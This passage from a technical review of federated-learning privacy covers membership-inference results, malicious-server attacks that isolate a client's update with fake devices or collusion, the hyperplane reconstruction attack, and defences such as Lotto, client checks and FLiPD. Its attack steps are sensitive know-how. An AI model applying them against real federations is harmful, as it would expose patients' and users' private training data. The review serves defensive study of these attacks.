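| Loss-Series | 0.66, 13.3% | 0.46, 2.8% | 0.50, 3.1% |
| FedMIA-II | 0.68, 1.5% | 0.56, 5.5% | 0.55, 5.4% |
| FTA-C | 0.60, 3.3% | 0.49, 1.1% | 0.45, 1.8% |
| SeqMIA | 0.70, 0.0% | 0.52, 0.0% | 0.66, 0.0% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that CoFedMID is robust to these attacks, and most of the figures support this. However, FedMIA-II identified more than three times as many training examples from a coalition as from an undefended group. With a coalition of five clients, SeqMIA's AUC was also close to its undefended level, although it identified no training examples at the strict threshold.

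Some AUCs in the tests are below 0.5, which means that members tend to get lower scores than non-members, so the attacker can do better by reversing its guesses. In one CIFAR-10 test with evenly divided data, FedMIA-II had an AUC of 0.57 without a defence and 0.38 with CoFedMID. Reversing the scores turns 0.38 into 0.62, so the defence made the attack stronger. One would expect this if defended records stand out because the model fits them less well. In other runs with apparently the same settings, the AUC was 0.52, so the effect may not be consistent.

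A stronger attacker might also work out which classes a member used in each round, since updates can reveal the labels of the training data. It could then ignore the rounds that did not use a given record, or compare them with the rounds that did. Bai and colleagues did not test this.

### Uneven data and larger groups

Hospitals usually have different mixes of patients, and uneven data make membership inference easier. Bai and colleagues varied how unevenly the classes were spread among the clients, with two clients in the coalition. The table shows the share of CIFAR-100 members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

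| Attack | Even data, no defence | Even data, CoFedMID | Very uneven data, no defence | Very uneven data, CoFedMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-Series | 10.8% | 2.6% | 49.9% | 11.6% |
| FedMIA-I | 4.7% | 0.5% | 75.5% | 2.2% |
| FedMIA-II | 12.6% | 3.0% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| SeqMIA | 11.8% | 0.0% | 63.8% | 0.5% |

CoFedMID removed most of the extra leakage and lowered accuracy by about one point. With very uneven data, Loss-Series still found about as many members of the coalition's training data as it did with even data and no defence. On CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data, Avg-Cosine still found 13.9% of members.

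Larger coalitions lose more accuracy because they leave out more training data in each round. With five defenders out of ten, CoFedMID lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by three points, while DP-SGD reduced it by five, Mixup by six, HAMP by ten and plain noise by 18. When all ten clients used a defence, CoFedMID lowered accuracy by four points and SeqMIA reached an AUC of 0.69. DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 16 points, and SeqMIA still reached an AUC of 0.98 and found 47% of members at the strict threshold.

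The results were similar in federations of 5 to 30 clients. There is no evidence of how the method would work with thousands of phones, where members would also drop out often and leave noise in the global model.

### No formal guarantee, and members who must trust each other

CoFedMID provides no epsilon or other mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn. In its tests, seven attacks did worse on image classifiers, but a new attack might do better. The class assignment also requires labelled data, so the method does not work for models that learn without labels.

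Bai and colleagues assume that the coordinator and all members are honest and that nobody tampers with the model. The coordinator never sees the members' records or models, but it knows each member's noise and class schedule. If it colluded with the server, the server could subtract the noise and tell when each record was in use. In a coalition of two, either member can work out the other's noise from its own, but with three or more, a single member other than the coordinator cannot. The defence does not protect clients outside the coalition.

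### Earlier ways of removing noise

Older methods also add noise and take it away again, but they put the trust elsewhere. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *An Accuracy-Lossless Perturbation Method for Defending Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe the scheme mentioned earlier in which the server sends clients a disturbed model. It relies on ReLU networks, whose units leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying everything that enters such a unit by 5 therefore multiplies its output by 5. A tiny network with two weights in a row shows how the server recovers the true result:

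1. The true weights are 2 and 3. An input of 1 becomes 2 after the first weight and 6 after the second.
2. The server multiplies the first weight by a secret 5, divides the second by 5 and adds a secret 0.7 to it. It sends the client weights of 10 and 1.3.
3. The client's input becomes 10 and then 13. If the correct answer is 5, the client sees an error of 8, when the true error is 1. Its gradient for the second weight is 8 × 10 = 80.
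4. The client sends this gradient and a second number, from which the server can calculate that the added 0.7 accounts for 70 of the 80. The server divides the remaining 10 by its secret 5 and gets 2, the gradient that the true model would have given.

In tests, a curious client's membership attack was right about 50% of the time against CoFedMID, no better than guessing, and about 60% of the time against three earlier defences. Yang and colleagues reported only this overall success rate, so a few records could still have been exposed.

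The server has to be honest because it sees every client's true gradients. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the method with encryption if clients do not trust the server. The clients also never see the true model, so they cannot get reliable predictions from it. If the server gave them the true model to use on their own patients, the model would have no protection. CoFedMID instead hides the members' models from the server and leaves the noise-free global model open to everyone.

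*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) proposes a simpler scheme in which every client adds independent noise and relies on the average to cancel most of it. This requires no coordinator or trust between clients, but it does require many clients. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.03 in the average of ten clients and 0.003 in the average of 1,000, while two CoFedMID members can cancel theirs completely. The noise is meant to stop attackers from reconstructing training data from individual models, which is a different attack from membership inference.

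*Dordis* leaves enough noise in the sum for a privacy guarantee. CoFedMID removes all the noise, which keeps the global model more accurate but gives it no such guarantee.

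## A dishonest server against noise and secure aggregation together

Most of the systems described so far assume that the server follows the protocol, even if it studies everything it receives. In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) showed that a malicious server can reconstruct clients' training records even when the clients use secure aggregation and each add a share of the noise.

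### The assumptions that fail

In any ordinary project, the server can add devices, choose the clients for each round and set the model they train. The attack uses these powers and does not break the masks or the mathematics of the noise.

Secure aggregation and divided noise both need enough honest clients in the round. To isolate one client, the server fills the rest of the round with devices it controls, which send zeros and add no noise. The sum then contains only the target's update and its share of the noise. In the earlier example with 100 clients, that share alone gave an epsilon of about 92 for one round.

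Adding such devices is possible in practice. For a research project, Google researchers put 189 of their own devices into the training of a Gboard model alongside real phones. That many would be enough to isolate a phone in a round of 100, but not in Gboard's private rounds, which had at least 6,500 phones. A small group of employees could also carry out the attack at an honest company. Boenisch and colleagues point out that two or three employees can often approve a code change, so the group could attack a few rounds and leave the rest of training untouched.

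A server that controls the model can read more from the exposed update. For each record, the gradient of a first-layer neuron's weights is a scaled copy of the input. Normally many records activate the same neuron, so their copies blend together. Boenisch and colleagues used a model in which each neuron reacts to only a few records, so more of the copies stay separate.

### What the server recovered

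In one test, rounds had 50 participants, and each honest participant trained on 20 photographs from CIFAR-10. The server controlled the other participants.

| Honest participants, including the target | Share of the target's photographs the server could separate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 40 | 0% |

(Boenisch and colleagues give 95% for the first row in their text.) The attack therefore needs control of a large part of the round.

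These figures count photographs that the server could separate from the others, and the separated copies still contain noise. But the same photograph often appears in the gradients of many neurons, up to 70 out of 1,000 in one test, and averaging the copies removes much of the noise. The attack also recovered text from film reviews. The protection was uneven because clipping limits the length of a whole layer's gradient, so a few neurons can keep large gradients, and the noise hides the records in them less well.

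Most of the examples used weak noise, with a total of 0.1 times the clipping length. Even if all 100 participants had been honest, epsilon would have been about 92 for a single round. If the total noise were equal to the clipping length, the target's own share would be ten times larger and the copies would be worse. The results show that a dishonest server can remove the other clients' noise, but they are weaker evidence of how clear the pictures would be in a system with a small epsilon.

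A server that recovers a record also learns that the record was in the training data, even if it did not have the record beforehand. If it already has a candidate record, it can compare the candidate with the recovered copies, and even a noisy copy may be enough for a match. Failing to find a match is only weak evidence that the candidate was not a member, since the attack misses some records. The server could also run the passive attacks described earlier without altering the model, because fake participants are enough to expose the target's update.

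### Trusting the server or adding full local noise

Checking that participants add the right noise would not stop the attack, because the noise also has to be secret. A fake device could train honestly, add the correct noise and prove both, then tell the server its exact values so that the server could subtract them.

The noise still stops some attacks that defeat secure aggregation alone. In an earlier attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the server sends most clients a model that produces zero gradients, so only the target's update remains in the sum. The other clients are honest and still add their noise, so the target keeps the full protection.

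Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise to protect themselves without relying on anyone else. By the formula given earlier, a model with a million parameters and 1,000 clients has a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.64 when the clients divide the noise. If each client added enough noise to protect itself alone, the same ratio would require a million clients. Phone networks might reach that number, but hospital consortia cannot. Users also rarely control the training software on their phones, so they may be unable to add more noise.

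### The hyperplane attack

*Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack that recovers much larger batches. The server sends a client a series of slightly different models and compares the gradients the client returns. Each comparison narrows down where the records lie, until the server can separate them one by one.

Diana and colleagues tested the attack on 4,096 records of people's movements, measured by smartphone sensors. They compared it with the altered models that Boenisch and colleagues used.

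| Rounds of attack | Records recovered, hyperplane attack | Records recovered, earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 32% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 71% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 99.98% | 2.2% |

They also proved why the earlier method does badly on large batches. It can recover only records that a flat boundary can separate from all the others. For random data with a fixed number of measurements, the share of such records falls towards zero as the batch grows.

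The tests used small networks, and each client computed one gradient on its whole dataset per round. In ordinary federated averaging, clients take several training steps per round, a case Diana and colleagues leave to future work.

Diana and colleagues argue that secure aggregation would not stop the attack, because the server could still recover all the records from the sum, though it could not always tell whose they were. The only robust defence they know of, which they did not test, is local differential privacy, because it disturbs the values the server needs to compare. Their reasoning applies to any noise in the sum, so divided noise should also work as long as the other participants are honest. Local noise is necessary when the server can choose the other participants. In either case, the noise must be large enough for the whole series of rounds, because after 50 rounds the separation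 between the attacker's two bell curves is about seven times as large as after one.

### Taking the choice of participants away from the server

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* had already noted in 2019 that an adversary could control a much larger share of a round than of the whole population. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Lotto*, designed a way to keep the two shares close. With 200,000 clients and 200 places in a round, it works as follows:

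1. Each client has a secret key from a registry that the server does not run. It combines the key with the round number to calculate a random-looking number and a proof that the number is correct.
2. If the number is in the lowest 0.13% of the possible range, the client volunteers. About 260 clients do so, to allow for chance.
3. The server picks 200 of the volunteers.
4. Every participant checks the others' proofs and confirms that they all received the same list. If a check fails, it stops.

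A dishonest server can still discard up to 60 honest volunteers, which raises the share of colluding clients by about 30%. If 1,000 of the 200,000 clients collude, a server that chooses participants freely can fill the whole round with them. With Lotto, the probability that they make up more than 5% of a round is about one in eight million.

Jiang and colleagues calculated that a handwriting model trained with Skellam noise had an epsilon of 1.8 with Lotto and 265 when the server could manipulate the selection of participants. Lotto made rounds less than 10% longer, although each participant spent up to 40% more time.

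Their analysis also shows how colluding clients can expose an individual update under secure aggregation. Suppose 50 clients take part and any 35 can rebuild a secret. If 20 collude, the server can tell 15 honest clients that the target dropped out and the other 15 that it did not. Each group, together with the colluders, has the 35 shares needed to rebuild one of the target's two secrets, so the server can remove both masks.

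Lotto does not stop the server from altering the model, but the privacy guarantee from clipping and noise holds for any model the server sends. A round with mostly honest devices and enough noise therefore limits this attack too. Lotto still depends on the registry, because if the server can register thousands of fake devices, the random draw will select them in proportion to their number. Jiang and colleagues expect registration to require proof of identity, which would make fake devices expensive to register. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, by contrast, allows for the possibility that the server bribes or impersonates the third party that runs such a registry.

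Small consortia need Lotto less because all their members can take part in every round. The members usually know one another, so fake hospitals are unlikely, but real hospitals can still collude.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* also suggests secure hardware on the clients' devices, which could prove to the other clients that each one had added its noise correctly and kept it secret. A fake device could not then reveal its noise to the server.

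### Noise that fake clients cannot remove

In 2023, Boenisch and colleagues considered a protocol that would add the full noise to the sum before the server sees it, without relying on the clients. They knew of no such protocol and expected one to require too much communication. Clover, published two years later, does this with three servers, so fake clients cannot weaken the noise. Its integrity checks guard against one dishonest server.

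Clients still have to trust that no two of the servers will collude, and they have no easy way to tell whether the three servers belong to independent organisations. With Google's trusted hardware, clients also don't have to add the noise themselves, but they have to trust the chip makers instead.

### Clients that check the model

Clients can also inspect each model before training on it. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested this against four recent attacks in which the server alters the model to reconstruct data. Each client runs three checks:

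- It looks for unnatural patterns in the weights, such as neurons that are nearly identical.
- It compares the new model's loss on its own records with that of the model it trained last time. A sudden jump is suspicious.
- It compares the gradients of the two models in the same way, because one of the attacks makes them unusually small.

The checks caught every altered model in 22 set-ups with 10 or 100 clients. With ten clients, they also flagged 34% of the legitimate models in one set-up and 24% in another. Stricter thresholds lowered these figures to about 4% and still caught nearly all the attacks. Over 200 rounds, a 4% rate means about eight false alarms per client, so if the server attacked a client once, only about one in nine of that client's alarms would be real.

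The checks still worked when only 30% of clients took part in each round. This partly answers Boenisch and colleagues' objection that clients cannot recognise a tampered model because they see only some of the rounds. The tests did not include the hyperplane attack, but the first check should detect it because the attack's neurons all have the same weights.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, propose a similar check and argue that a server cannot make such attacks both highly effective and hard to detect, especially in networks with normalisation layers and clients that take several training steps. They suggest that realistic projects may not need the check. Their argument covers the reconstruction of records from altered models, so it does not apply to passive membership inference, which needs no altered model.

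Carletti and colleagues did not test the checks against attackers who tried to evade them. A server might change the model gradually, so that no single round shows a jump. Fake participants leave no trace in the model, so a server that only wants to isolate an update can send everyone a normal model. Boenisch and colleagues suggest publishing each round's model to stop the server from sending a special version to its target.

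### A server that checks its clients

The gradient audit by Kuehne-Schlinkert, the safeguard for industrial consortia mentioned earlier, instead has a trusted server check the clients. Kuehne-Schlinkert excludes the case of a dishonest server and notes that such a server could use the audit to probe clients.

In each round, the server sends 16 examples that the clients could not have predicted. Each client computes the gradient of its copy of the model on these examples and returns a short fingerprint of the result. A client that has altered its copy returns a different fingerprint. The comparison allows small differences because processors round numbers differently.

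The table shows results from a five-client test on CIFAR-10.

| Behaviour of the attacking client | Caught by the audit |
|---|---|
| Alters the model to extract information, by either of two methods | 48 of 48 |
| Does the same to a second copy and answers from the untouched one | 0 of 48 |
| Only studies the models it receives | None |

The fingerprints raised no false alarms in 320 tests of honest clients. The server's work took 32 milliseconds per round in the larger network, and each reply was about 4 kilobytes. But a client can escape detection by keeping a second copy of the model, and no check of the client's answers can prevent this, because the answers are correct.

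The passive attacker is a serious threat here, since a strong membership attack in the same setting found 15.8% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Kuehne-Schlinkert tried to detect passive attackers by the extra time their calculations take. Comparing response times between clients worked in steady conditions but wrongly flagged half of the honest clients when simulated network delays varied by about 200 milliseconds. Comparing each client's response times with its own earlier ones avoided false alarms in the main test but never caught the attacker. The results also changed between identical runs on one idle computer.

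### Hidden updates can be poisoned

Secure aggregation makes malicious clients harder to detect, because the server cannot see what any one of them sends. The usual defences against sabotage compare individual updates, so a server cannot use them with the simplest form of secure aggregation. Krum, for example, keeps the update closest to its neighbours, and other methods discard extreme values.

Poisoned updates can damage a model and help an attacker learn about other clients' data. A client can make the model worse on a chosen record, as the malicious server did in tests by Nasr and colleagues, then look for a correction in the next global model. The masks that protect the other clients from the server also hide this manipulation. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) deals with a related threat, in which malicious updates help reconstruct other clients' data.

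Removing the masks would not solve the problem either. Kuehne-Schlinkert describes AgrEvader, an attack that hides a poisoned update among the effects of clean samples, so the usual filters do not detect it. A simplified version would also pass the gradient audit, which checks the client's copy of the model, not the client's update.

Differential privacy can cover this gap, because its limit on membership inference also holds against poisoning, as long as the honest clients clip their updates and the sum has enough noise. At a large epsilon that limit is weak, so filtering may matter more.

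### FLiPD, which filters updates without seeing them

Chandran, Önen and Schneider (2026), in *FLiPD*, try to resolve the conflict by filtering updates inside the encrypted computation. Two servers carry out each round:

1. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. One part is only a short seed, so the upload is almost the same size as an unprotected update.
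2. The servers count the bits in which each pair of updates differs, without seeing the updates themselves. They add up each client's differences from all the others.
3. They exclude any update whose total is more than two standard deviations from the average. Neither server learns which updates this removes.
4. They add up the remaining updates while these are still hidden, and each server adds its own noise.
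5. The clients receive two parts of the result and combine them into the new global model.

Chandran and colleagues say that, because the servers add the noise, the design stays secure even if most clients collude with one server. Each server is also meant to add enough noise for half the stated epsilon, so the honest server's noise alone should give more protection than the design promises.

But the rule for sizing the noise is unsound. Chandran and colleagues set it from the standard deviation of the clients' totals, which they treat as a limit on how far apart two updates can be. Suppose four clients send 1100, 0011, 1010 and 0101. Each update differs from one of the others in four bits and from the other two in two bits, so every total is 8. The standard deviation is zero, and the servers would add no noise even though all the updates are different. Counting bits also ignores how much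 each bit matters. In a 32-bit whole number, changing one bit can change the value by 1 or by two billion. The rule therefore cannot guarantee the stated epsilon. The same design could use a fixed clipping length instead, but the clients would then have to prove that they had clipped their updates, or the servers would have to clip them inside the encrypted computation.

The design also assumes that both servers follow the protocol and do not collude, so it does not protect against the attack by Boenisch and colleagues if one organisation controls both. That organisation could rebuild every client's update without any noise.

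Most of the communication comes from filtering. With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, each client uploads 0.4 MB per round, but the servers exchange 7 GB, of which 6.8 GB is for filtering. With 500,000 parameters, the servers exchange 35 GB. Chandran and colleagues state that filtering traffic grows with the square of the number of clients, but in their figures the total only doubles when the number of clients doubles.

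The table compares the accuracy of FLiPD and ordinary averaging when 20% of clients were malicious, for a model that recognised people's activities from phone sensors and another that recognised handwritten digits.

| Attack | Activities, ordinary averaging | Activities, FLiPD | Digits, ordinary averaging | Digits, FLiPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 86.7% | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Wrong labels in the training data | 63.3% | 66.5% | 77.2% | 68.8% |
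| Updates designed to defeat Krum | 91.0% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 85.5% |
| Updates designed to defeat trimming | 84.2% | 77.1% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| Enlarged updates | 93.7% | 88.3% | 90.7% | 89.6% |

FLiPD did better than ordinary averaging in only two of the eight tests with an attack. The filter also excludes about 5% of updates when everyone is honest, likely from clients with unusual data. FLAME, an older design that also combines filtering with noise, reached 86.9% and 83.6% against wrong labels, so better filters exist, though FLAME requires more communication. Chandran and colleagues tested attacks that reduce accuracy, but not poisoned updates that strengthen membership inference, which may be too small for this filter to detect.
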